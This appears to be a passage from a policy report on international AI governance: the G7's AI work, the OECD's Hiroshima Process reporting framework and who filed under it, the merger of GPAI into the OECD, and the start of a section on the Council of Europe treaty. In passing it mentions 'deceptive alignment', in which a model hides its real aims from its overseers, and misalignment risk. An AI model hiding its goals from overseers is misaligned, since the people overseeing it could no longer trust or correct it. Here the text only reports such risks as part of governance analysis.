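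Much of the leaders' AI work at Evian ran through other channels. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they assigned finance ministers and central bank governors work on frontier models, the most capable AI models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that this work would cover effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Such access is worth far more to a government than membership of the Friends Group, and it depends on the United States and its companies.

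By September some members were considering a new organisation. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to counterparts about setting one up to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers did not go that far when they met online on 20 October. 春夏冬 reports that the French chair's statement listed a high-level group to co-ordinate the G7's work as one option, but did not commit to creating it. For practical work, the statement pointed to existing bodies and tools, including the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima questionnaire. The journalist thinks this helps Japan, which already helps run the existing process, because a new institution would have started a contest over its design and leadership.

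The ministers discussed cyberattacks, misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control, as well as what developers could do about such risks at every stage, including before release. Most of this was already in the 2023 code, which suggests that by 2026 the G7 no longer had trouble agreeing on what developers should do, but it still had no way to make them do it.

Outside assessments of the G7 do not show whether the code has worked. The G7 Research Group tracks the leaders' promises and found that digital matters made up 47% of their commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Evian. Those figures measure how much attention the leaders gave to digital matters. The group also scores governments' compliance with selected summit promises, from −1 for failure to +1 for full compliance. But the code's 11 actions are for developers, so a government could score +1 for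 promoting the code while companies in its territory ignored it.

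## The OECD collects company reports on the G7 code

When G7 leaders welcomed the code of conduct in October 2023, no one was responsible for finding out whether developers followed it. The G7 gave the OECD that job in 2024. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a questionnaire, the Reporting Framework, in which organisations describe how they apply the code's 11 actions. By 30 November 2026, it had published 60 reports but had not checked their accuracy.

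### From Trento to the launch

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD only for ways to monitor voluntary use of the code. The task was new to the OECD and gave it no authority to require companies to respond.

A task force of 17 organisations advised on the questions. Its members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The companies the G7 most wanted to monitor therefore helped to write the questions, and two of the six have never answered them.

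The OECD tested a draft of the questions with 20 organisations between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that the organisations came from ten countries and included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. None came from France or Italy, although both are in the G7. The participants liked the code's coverage but found the questions repetitive and some terms unclear, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. They also worried about what would happen to confidential information in their answers. The G7 settled on the final version of the questions at the end of the year.

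The framework opened on 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already agreed to file by 15 April. Speakers at the summit were lukewarm about voluntary reporting. Sara Hooker, a vice-president at Cohere, a Canadian company that makes AI models for businesses, doubted that voluntary commitments would be much use in the long run, but saw some value in the OECD's version because every company answered the same questions. Companies had each responded in their own way to an earlier set of pledges, made in Seoul in May 2024. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, thought the voluntary commitments added another layer of complexity for developers.

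Organised business was more positive. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) called the framework "a promising potential tool", while stressing that companies would take part at their own discretion. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

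| Section | Questions | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation defines and classifies risks |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects copyrighted content |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes its systems' capabilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff on its risk policies |
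| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What it does to reduce environmental risks from AI |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

Only one of the 39 questions is a yes-or-no question. The rest are open-ended, with no length limit on answers, and some have several parts. The question on information security has five, ranging from limiting access to model weights to detecting employees who might steal secrets.

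An organisation could file if it was based in an OECD member country, a GPAI member country or a place that adheres to the OECD Recommendation, and it did not have to be a large developer. The G7 had left open in the code what counts as "advanced" AI. The OECD applied its general definition of an AI system, which allowed almost any organisation in these places to file. The first filers included a preparatory school in Korea and a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees.

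Under the first version's rules, set out in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. According to a notice on the public register, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, and a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

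The rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its own report. Removal is the closest thing the G7 code has to a penalty. But the OECD is unlikely to discover these cases itself, because its staff don't compare reports with what companies do. A journalist, a regulator or a former employee would probably have to alert them.

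### Three studies of the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and a twentieth in May. That September it published its own review, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), which groups the practices in the 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven themes.

Developers of highly capable models reported setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Larger technology companies focused more on risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar tools were mostly still being tested, mainly by larger firms. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses put the information in contracts. Few organisations had much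 contact with civil society.

The review usefully describes what companies were willing to write down, but it can't show how common these practices are, because all 20 organisations had volunteered. The OECD's online summary of the review, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, goes too far when it concludes that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception".

Researchers led from the University of Tokyo interviewed the people who had written the reports at seven Japanese and four American companies in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes per company (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). They promised not to identify who said what. In June they discussed the results with most of the interviewees, along with Japanese officials and academics. By July they had added Anthropic to the interviews, according to the University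 of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). Most of the filers they did not reach were smaller organisations, so the findings mainly reflect large companies.

The companies interviewed had written their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies that they were following new norms, and others hoped to influence regulators at home. Companies that sell to businesses wanted something to show their customers, while others wrote for the general public, shareholders or their own staff. Some companies mostly rearranged what they had already published, but others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to all the departments that had to contribute.

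Many interviewees could not tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give. A few thought the framework was too little known for outsiders to care about it. One suggested that companies would take it much more seriously if shareholders and institutional investors did.

The third study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), looked beyond the companies that had filed reports. The researchers worked at or with the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research groups in Washington. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the AI field as a whole. Google, Microsoft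 and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon by the time the study came out.

Bogen and colleagues were nonetheless the most critical of the three teams. Most reports did not separate what an organisation was already doing from what it planned to do. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. They tended to say they had policies on privacy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. The researchers partly blamed the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something, not how it does it. Even in a sample recruited from the AI community, about half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

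### Flexibility against comparability

The companies' reports cannot be compared directly, although the G7 and the OECD wanted the framework to make it easier to compare how companies reduce risks. MLex told its readers at the launch that the reports would be "directly comparable". The answers that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the first question, both filed on 15 April 2025, illustrate the problem. The question asks how an organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

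OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in several paragraphs. The company scores its models' capabilities in certain risk categories. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. OpenAI also rates risks by how likely they are and how much damage they could do, and sorts them into those it accepts, those it must reduce, and those that require a redesign, escalation or avoidance. It lists eight areas that get particular attention, including help with chemical and biological attacks, bias, and privacy.

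Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence that refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire this way. The approach was reasonable, since a company that faces many similar questionnaires can keep one set of pages up to date for all of them. But readers have to leave the OECD's site to compare the two companies. The linked pages may also have changed since April 2025, in which case the report no longer records what Anthropic was doing when it filed.

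Even full answers can be hard to compare. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, with one set for misuse and another for "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Google and OpenAI both report using capability thresholds, but neither answer specifies what a model would have to do to cross one, so readers can't tell from the reports whether the two companies would hold back the same model.

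A report's length is a poor guide to its content. Bogen and colleagues list reports ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and Microsoft's is the longest. Anthropic's is 10 pages and OpenAI's is 30. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, filed 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The reports also differ in scope. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on specific models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one report covers a specific model while the other covers only company-wide policies.

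The form's open-ended questions helped to attract this range of organisations, some of which might have stayed away if the questions had been more demanding. A telephone company and a model developer could both answer them, and a small firm could leave out what it didn't know. Some of the Tokyo interviewees also liked the vague definition of "advanced", because it let them report on AI agents and improved small models without waiting for the OECD to rewrite the form.

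Bogen and colleagues argue that a company with strong safety practices gains little from reporting if outsiders can't distinguish it from a company with weak ones, and that this problem grows over time. Companies may still resist closer comparison because it could expose their own gaps. Something like this happened at the June meeting in Tokyo, where Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of the reports and some participants objected strongly. The researchers also came to oppose simple rankings, warning that companies would write for the score and make their reports less informative. That danger is real, but it applies more to crude scores than to comparison in general. The OECD could have required every developer to state its thresholds without ranking anyone.

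### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting. It had tested the draft with organisations from seven countries. The stated purpose was broader participation, "with a particular focus on small and medium enterprises" (OECD, 2026). The OECD also wanted more reports from companies that build applications on other companies' models or use AI in their work.

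The seven sections remain, but organisations now begin by ticking whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems. Symbols beside each question show which of these groups should answer it. Bogen and colleagues had recommended matching questions to roles, and organisations in the first round had made similar requests to the OECD.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces much of the free text with tick-boxes. To describe how it classifies risks, an organisation can now tick that it keeps its own list of risk types, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follows an external framework or consults outsiders. OpenAI and Google could presumably both tick the box for thresholds, which would make that similarity easy to see. To compare where the thresholds lie, readers need the free-text answers to a follow-up question, where organisations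 without formal thresholds may describe how they make decisions instead.

Some of the new questions are more detailed than the old ones. The first version had a question about when, "if at all", testing takes place in secure environments. Version 2.0 lists 15 specific measures, such as cutting test systems off from the internet and switching off high-impact capabilities during tests. Organisations should also explain who can authorise a model's release and what evidence that person needs. They can report how they monitor AI agents that interact with other agents, which the 2025 form did not cover.

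The copyright section is weaker. The "safeguards" a company can tick include training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data and cleaning or converting data as part of a "transformative" process. These phrases come from the arguments AI companies use in American copyright disputes to defend training on other people's work. A company that ticks them states its legal position without explaining what it does to protect authors.

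### Who has filed

The register for 30 November 2026 lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 2026 reports came from organisations that had also filed in 2025, and the other 19 came from new ones. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains the increase. French newcomers included RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal technology company.

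Version 2.0 therefore seems to have attracted the application builders and AI users it was meant for. The register does not give the size of each organisation, so it is harder to tell how many small businesses joined. Version 2.0 did less to attract developers of large models, among whom Cohere was the only prominent newcomer.

| Large developer | Advised on the first questionnaire | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 |
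|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Pledges were a poor predictor of who would file. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number at 57 in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Six months after the launch, about 20 of the pledged organisations had filed. Amazon, Mistral AI and the Japanese technology group SoftBank were among those that had not. Anthropic and the Japanese companies NTT and Hitachi filed without appearing on the pledge list.

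By the end of November, all nine organisations that filed only in 2025 had gone more than a year without filing another report. The first version's rules required a report at least every 12 months and allowed the OECD to delist an organisation that missed the deadline. All nine reports were still on the register, so the OECD does not seem to have enforced the rule. For version 2.0 it used softer wording and "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

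Some developers are absent because the entry rules excluded them. China belonged to none of the eligible groups when the framework opened, so Chinese developers could not report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that had joined Japan's Friends Group but whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 were EU members whose position was unclear. Meta and xAI, as American companies, were eligible.

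The OECD planned a second review, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion. The review does not appear to have come out by the end of November. The register doesn't show which companies met the deadline, because 31 of the 35 reports have the same publication date, 2 October.

### Whether reporting changes what companies do

Supporters of the framework mostly argue that filling in the form is useful in itself. Someone has to ask the legal, security and research teams for answers, and a question nobody can answer reveals a gap. Many of the Tokyo interviewees described such benefits, even when they had written the report for outsiders. According to the OECD's review, several participants also found that the exercise clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Some organisations used it to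 compare themselves with their peers.

The argument is most plausible for organisations that had not written down their policies before. It is less plausible for a developer that answered mainly with links to existing pages. Bogen and colleagues noticed the same pattern among developers of large models. The companies under the most public scrutiny had the most capacity to give detailed answers, but some gave less detail and relied on documents they had already published.

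The evidence for internal benefits comes almost entirely from people who chose to take part and had often written the report themselves, so they had some reason to present the work as worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues asked filers in their survey whether completing the framework had helped change internal policy, but did not publish a count of the answers. None of the three studies identifies a safety test that a company added, or a release that it delayed, because of the questionnaire.

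Companies may have adopted good practices to prepare for binding EU law, rather than to follow the G7 code, and then described them to the OECD. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey noted that companies in the first round of reporting often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

Research on another kind of corporate disclosure suggests that reporting can change behaviour. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of British companies that were required to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. However, the OECD's questionnaire is voluntary, and it doesn't produce a number like emissions that outsiders can compare from year to year.

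Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also examined how much large companies reveal about AI risks when they have no common format to follow. In early 2026, they collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They used a language model and human reviewers to record which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000.

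Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The study measured whether companies acknowledged risks in public, not whether they managed them.

These results make a reasonable case for asking companies standard questions, since so many disclose little when left to themselves. They also expose a weakness in the OECD's approach, which asks companies how they classify risks but lets them choose which ones to discuss. A developer could complete the original questionnaire without mentioning misalignment. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a fixed list of risks, plus others suited to their industry and role, and to name the measures that address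 each.

The 16 organisations that have filed twice offer the best chance so far to see whether anything changed. A reader could check whether a plan in a 2025 report had become a working practice by 2026. But the OECD changed the form between the two rounds, so a newly ticked box may only mean that the first form had no question about that practice.

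## The Global Partnership on AI joins the OECD

The OECD combined its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in July 2024, the same month it began testing its questionnaire for AI developers. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat since 2020 under an agreement that expired on 30 June 2024. The merged body started the next day and kept the GPAI name.

### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

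GPAI began as a more ambitious plan for an international study group on AI, which Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron called for in June 2018, shortly before the G7 summit at Charlevoix. The group would include experts from government, industry and civil society. According to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the two leaders wanted it to become "the global reference" on AI.

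That December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, the two governments presented the plan as the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which they modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The same week, Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that the panel would make it harder for countries to work together on AI. The founders were still looking for partners in May 2019. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the French digital affairs secretary, Cédric O, spoke of bringing in other countries, "especially within the G7".

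The United States was the main obstacle to the panel. At the Biarritz summit in August 2019, every other G7 member supported it. Negotiations then moved to the OECD, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). By January 2020 the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, but the United States was still "the lone holdout", Simonite reported in WIRED (*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, 2020).

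Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, gives the fullest account of the American objections. Canada and France, he writes, saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach to technology, while the Trump administration wanted nothing that recalled the IPCC and climate change. The name changed before the United States joined, so the change was more likely a concession to win the Americans over than a result of their joining, which is Wyckoff's explanation.

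The United States ended its boycott of GPAI on 28 May 2020, at a video meeting of G7 science ministers, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. A news item on Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, reported that the United States now wanted to help AI serve democratic rather than authoritarian interests. Wyckoff adds that Washington hoped to build a coalition that would isolate China. Washington also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as GPAI's foundation. GPAI started on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

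### GPAI's first four years

Wyckoff is a well-informed critic of what followed, but he has a stake in the matter. For more than a decade he ran the OECD directorate that handled AI, and he retired in July 2023, as the OECD's profile page *Andrew Wyckoff* records. He thinks the merger was the right outcome.

By his account, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and treated the OECD as a convenient legal host. Each set up a national centre for GPAI's experts. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, while the centre at Inria, a French research institute, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Other members came to feel that two countries controlled all the substantive work.

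Funding was a second problem. Governments find it very hard to pay into another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI's founders had also led them to expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

Wyckoff considers the confusion over GPAI's purpose its most basic fault. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted from the outset that officials would do that at the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. He blames this misunderstanding for the experts' frustration and for a lack of useful results. Members don't seem to have agreed on GPAI's purpose either. The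 Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (July 2024) still described GPAI as an initiative for "cooperation and policy coordination".

GPAI's experts gave a more positive account of their work. Their *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) counts about 150 experts, more than half of them scientists, and 18 projects delivered that year. The group's chair, Inma Martinez, wrote that governments had built some of its work into executive orders and AI directives, though she did not identify which.

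The same report supports Wyckoff's point about money. Canada and France provided the basic project funding, and new proposals needed extra money from any member willing to adopt them. The report also suggests that links between experts and governments were weak. Martinez explained that the experts could react to ChatGPT because she happened to have a direct relationship with a member government. GPAI existed to connect the two groups, so the experts' response should not have depended on a personal contact.

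### The hosting agreement runs out

GPAI (2024) explained the merger in a concept note dated 26 June 2024. A memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to agree, for reasons not stated in the note. They then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to settle on a permanent arrangement.

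At their summit in New Delhi in December 2023, ministers were still promising to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". They also welcomed a proposal from India, which held the chair, for a small working group on GPAI's future. Initially 18 members took part, and they met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March the group gave GPAI's Executive Council two options:

1. keep the existing governance structure, but with a secretariat outside the OECD
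2. create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name

The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. It asked for a design that would keep GPAI's name and identity, include a broad range of countries, serve the members and make it easy to work with the experts.

The concept note does not estimate the cost of the rejected option, an independent secretariat. That option would have needed a new host, a legal basis and a reliable income, and members had less than four months to arrange all three. Under the joint model, the OECD's financial rules would apply, so nobody would have to negotiate another memorandum to pay for the secretariat. This removed the problem that members had failed to solve in 2023. The secretariat that drafted the proposal was housed at the OECD, which gave it a stake in the result. But members insisted on changes, including clearer wording on the expert centres,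 equality between members and control of the budget.

The last steps were hurried. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment in writing, with silence counting as approval. On 3 July ministers met in New Delhi, where GPAI (2024) issued a declaration announcing "a renewed vision for GPAI". The declaration recalled the previous year's language about an independent identity, but also put GPAI into an integrated partnership with the OECD. India's government presented this as a diplomatic success. The Ministry of Electronics & IT wrote in *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) that the consensus "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse".

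### Who decides in the merged body

The concept note divides the integrated partnership into three governing bodies and a pool of experts.

| Part | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Sets the general direction, normally once a year |
| Plenary | Representatives of all members | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members; meets at least twice a year |
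| Steering Group | Some members, the three expert centres, and groups such as business and trade unions | Prepares the Plenary's decisions but takes none itself |
| Expert community | Specialists nominated by members or invited by OECD staff | Gives advice and works on projects |

Business, civil society, trade unions and the expert centres can speak in the Plenary but do not take part in its decisions. The expert community combined GPAI's expert group with the OECD's network of AI experts.

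Members take part on an "equal footing", which GPAI defined as making no distinction between them in how the partnership operates. The Plenary decides by consensus, so any member can block a project. Nationals of every member were also to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. So far, each pair of co-chairs has included one country from inside the OECD and one from outside: India and Slovakia in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Korea and Singapore in 2026.

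This equality doesn't extend to the OECD as a whole. The partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's budget, which OECD members adopt. India can help approve GPAI's spending plan but has no vote on the larger budget that pays for it. It also has no vote when the OECD Council revises the Recommendation on AI, which new GPAI members must accept.

In return, countries outside the OECD got cheaper membership. The concept note proposed an annual fee of €20,000 for members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement. The six non-OECD countries in the partnership would pay €120,000 a year between them, a small fraction of what Wyckoff thinks an international body needs. The rest of GPAI's funding comes mainly from the OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD members contribute. This funding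 is steadier than voluntary payments, but it leaves GPAI dependent on governments that could decide to spend less on AI. The country that chairs the Council must also pay for its meetings, as before.

### What the expert centres kept and lost

GPAI had three centres by 2024, after Japan added one in Tokyo at NICT, a national research institute. The Tokyo centre works mostly on generative AI. All three centres kept their national funding. Each has a seat on the Steering Group, attends the Plenary as an observer, and can propose practical projects. GPAI planned no new centres but left the possibility open.

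Before the merger, by Wyckoff's account, the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all of the main work programme. They have since lost control of it, and OECD staff now outline and draft its reports in consultation with the experts. The Plenary has to approve anything that carries the GPAI name.

The concept note created a separate "affiliated brand", with its own logo, for projects outside the approved programme. Experts send proposals for such projects to the members, who have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on the use of the brand. The partnership's budget does not pay for these projects. The arrangement gives experts more freedom than the Plenary would, because they don't have to wait for every government to agree on a text, and it also lets governments disown the results.

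GPAI held the first innovation workshop as its own event, but later workshops were described as associated with it. The first took place in Montreal in September 2023, with 80 participants from 18 countries. When the Tokyo centre held one in May 2025, with more than 170 participants, the OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* called it a "GPAI-associated project". CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the next Montreal event the same way in its title.

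CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, defends the division of labour in its *Rapport d'activités* (2025) as the partnership's strength, because the OECD can run policy projects that need consensus while the centres try out more exploratory ones. CEIMIA's chairman, John Hepburn, described the transition as a considerable challenge that the centre had met brilliantly. CEIMIA has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the OECD, so these statements are not strong evidence that the experts were content. However, the centre stayed productive. It reports 35 project outputs for the year to March 2025, out of 87 since 2021, although some of that work must have begun before the merger.

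CEIMIA's portfolio includes Weave, an open database it developed with the Centre for AI and Climate, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. Weave holds electricity readings from over two million British homes for researchers who study local demand. People in more than 40 countries have downloaded its data. A project like this depends much more on a sponsor and technical staff than on the agreement of 44 governments.

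### How much ChatGPT had to do with it

ChatGPT changed what GPAI worked on. Martinez wrote in GPAI's 2023 report that American members asked her to "pivot" from the planned activities and produce a quick analysis of generative AI. She called the centres and working group chairs together in January 2023, and experts and governments held a joint town hall on 15 May, a few days before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. A new project on the safety of generative AI followed. GPAI offered two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change for its September workshop, then cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested.

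The merger, by contrast, addressed a problem that members would have faced even if ChatGPT had never appeared. The hosting agreement had an end date, so they had to replace it, extend it or find another home for the secretariat. When GPAI explains in the concept note why members acted, it cites the expiry and the failed talks, and does not mention ChatGPT or generative AI. The advantages it claims for the joint body, such as lower costs and less duplication, would have applied equally in 2022, as would the complaints about Canadian and French control.

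ChatGPT may still have influenced which option members chose. By March 2024 the OECD was about to revise its AI principles, and the G7 was asking it to monitor the new code of conduct. A separate secretariat would have competed with the OECD for the same officials' attention. The New Delhi declaration also lists the British and Korean AI summits and the Hiroshima Process among the initiatives the partnership should work with, so ministers knew how many other efforts were under way. But no document from the negotiations shows that this determined their choice. The expiring contract explains the timing of the merger, and GPAI's older problems with money and control probably explain most of the decision to merge.

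### What the partnership has produced

The merged body held its autumn Plenary in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). At the Belgrade summit on 4 December, GPAI (2024) still had to confirm that its official name had not changed, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". In the rest of the Belgrade declaration, ministers promised more analysis and best practices on subjects from employment to biotechnology, but set no deadlines and made no new commitments for governments.

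Ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit. GPAI (2026) published a short summary by the co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea. It lists these priorities:

- more tracking of national AI policies, and live data on computing capacity and investment
- easier access to the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, and more participants in it
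- further analysis of AI agents and other new developments
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors

The OECD either began much of this work before the merger or was given it by the G7. It has tracked national AI policies since 2020, for example. It's therefore hard to tell what GPAI adds to these projects beyond its name and a larger group of governments to approve them. The policy toolkit is more likely to be something new, since the OECD has been developing it with countries outside the partnership. By November 2026 it was available on the OECD's AI website, where the menu on the *From dialogue to delivery* page describes it as a way for governments to map their policies and find examples from elsewhere.

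The list includes no new standards. Wyckoff had expected the merger to let GPAI's experts contribute directly to the OECD's recommendations and other soft law, as many of them had wanted from the start. That may still happen when the OECD next reviews its AI principles, but nineteen months after the merger, ministers still described GPAI's role as producing knowledge and practical tools.

The centres' own programme is similar. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes seven of the nine associated projects in the 2026 plan, including a mentoring scheme for AI start-ups, guidance on sharing government data and a network of laboratories that study AI at work. None of the seven is about auditing whether AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct, which was one of the bolder project ideas from the 2023 workshop.

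The size of the expert community is unclear. *About our work, partnerships and governance*, from the OECD, gives more than 500 specialists, while the OECD's page on the centres gives "240+".

### Who has joined

The merged partnership began with 44 countries and the European Union. In its announcement, the OECD (2024) stressed that they came from six continents. Just before the merger, GPAI had 29 members, including the EU, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). The 16 new members were all OECD countries that had never joined GPAI and now became members automatically. The six countries from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) were already in GPAI.

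Through the merger, the OECD brought six more governments into its AI work, including India and Brazil, without having to admit them to the organisation. GPAI gained members and a secure secretariat. Wyckoff considers GPAI's growth from 15 founding members to 29 its clearest success, and thinks the merged body is diverse enough to answer complaints about exclusion yet small enough to get things done. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hoped to learn from the experts of both organisations when making its own AI policy.

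New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, pay the €20,000 fee, be able to nominate qualified experts and show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights". Every existing member must also agree to admit them. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and ministers in Belgrade had named individual liberty and democracy among their shared values. In their summary, the co-chairs welcome the two countries on the basis of "shared values" but do not explain how members judged their applications.

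Ministers meeting in New Delhi in 2024 promised to focus particularly on low- and middle-income countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income. Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt have joined Japan's Friends Group, which requires much less of its members, but Senegal is still GPAI's only African member.

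## The Council of Europe completes a treaty

On 17 May 2024, foreign ministers from the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the only text from the four bodies that can legally bind governments. As of late October 2026 it was not yet in force, because five signatories must ratify it first and only the European Union had done so.

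### A timetable from before ChatGPT

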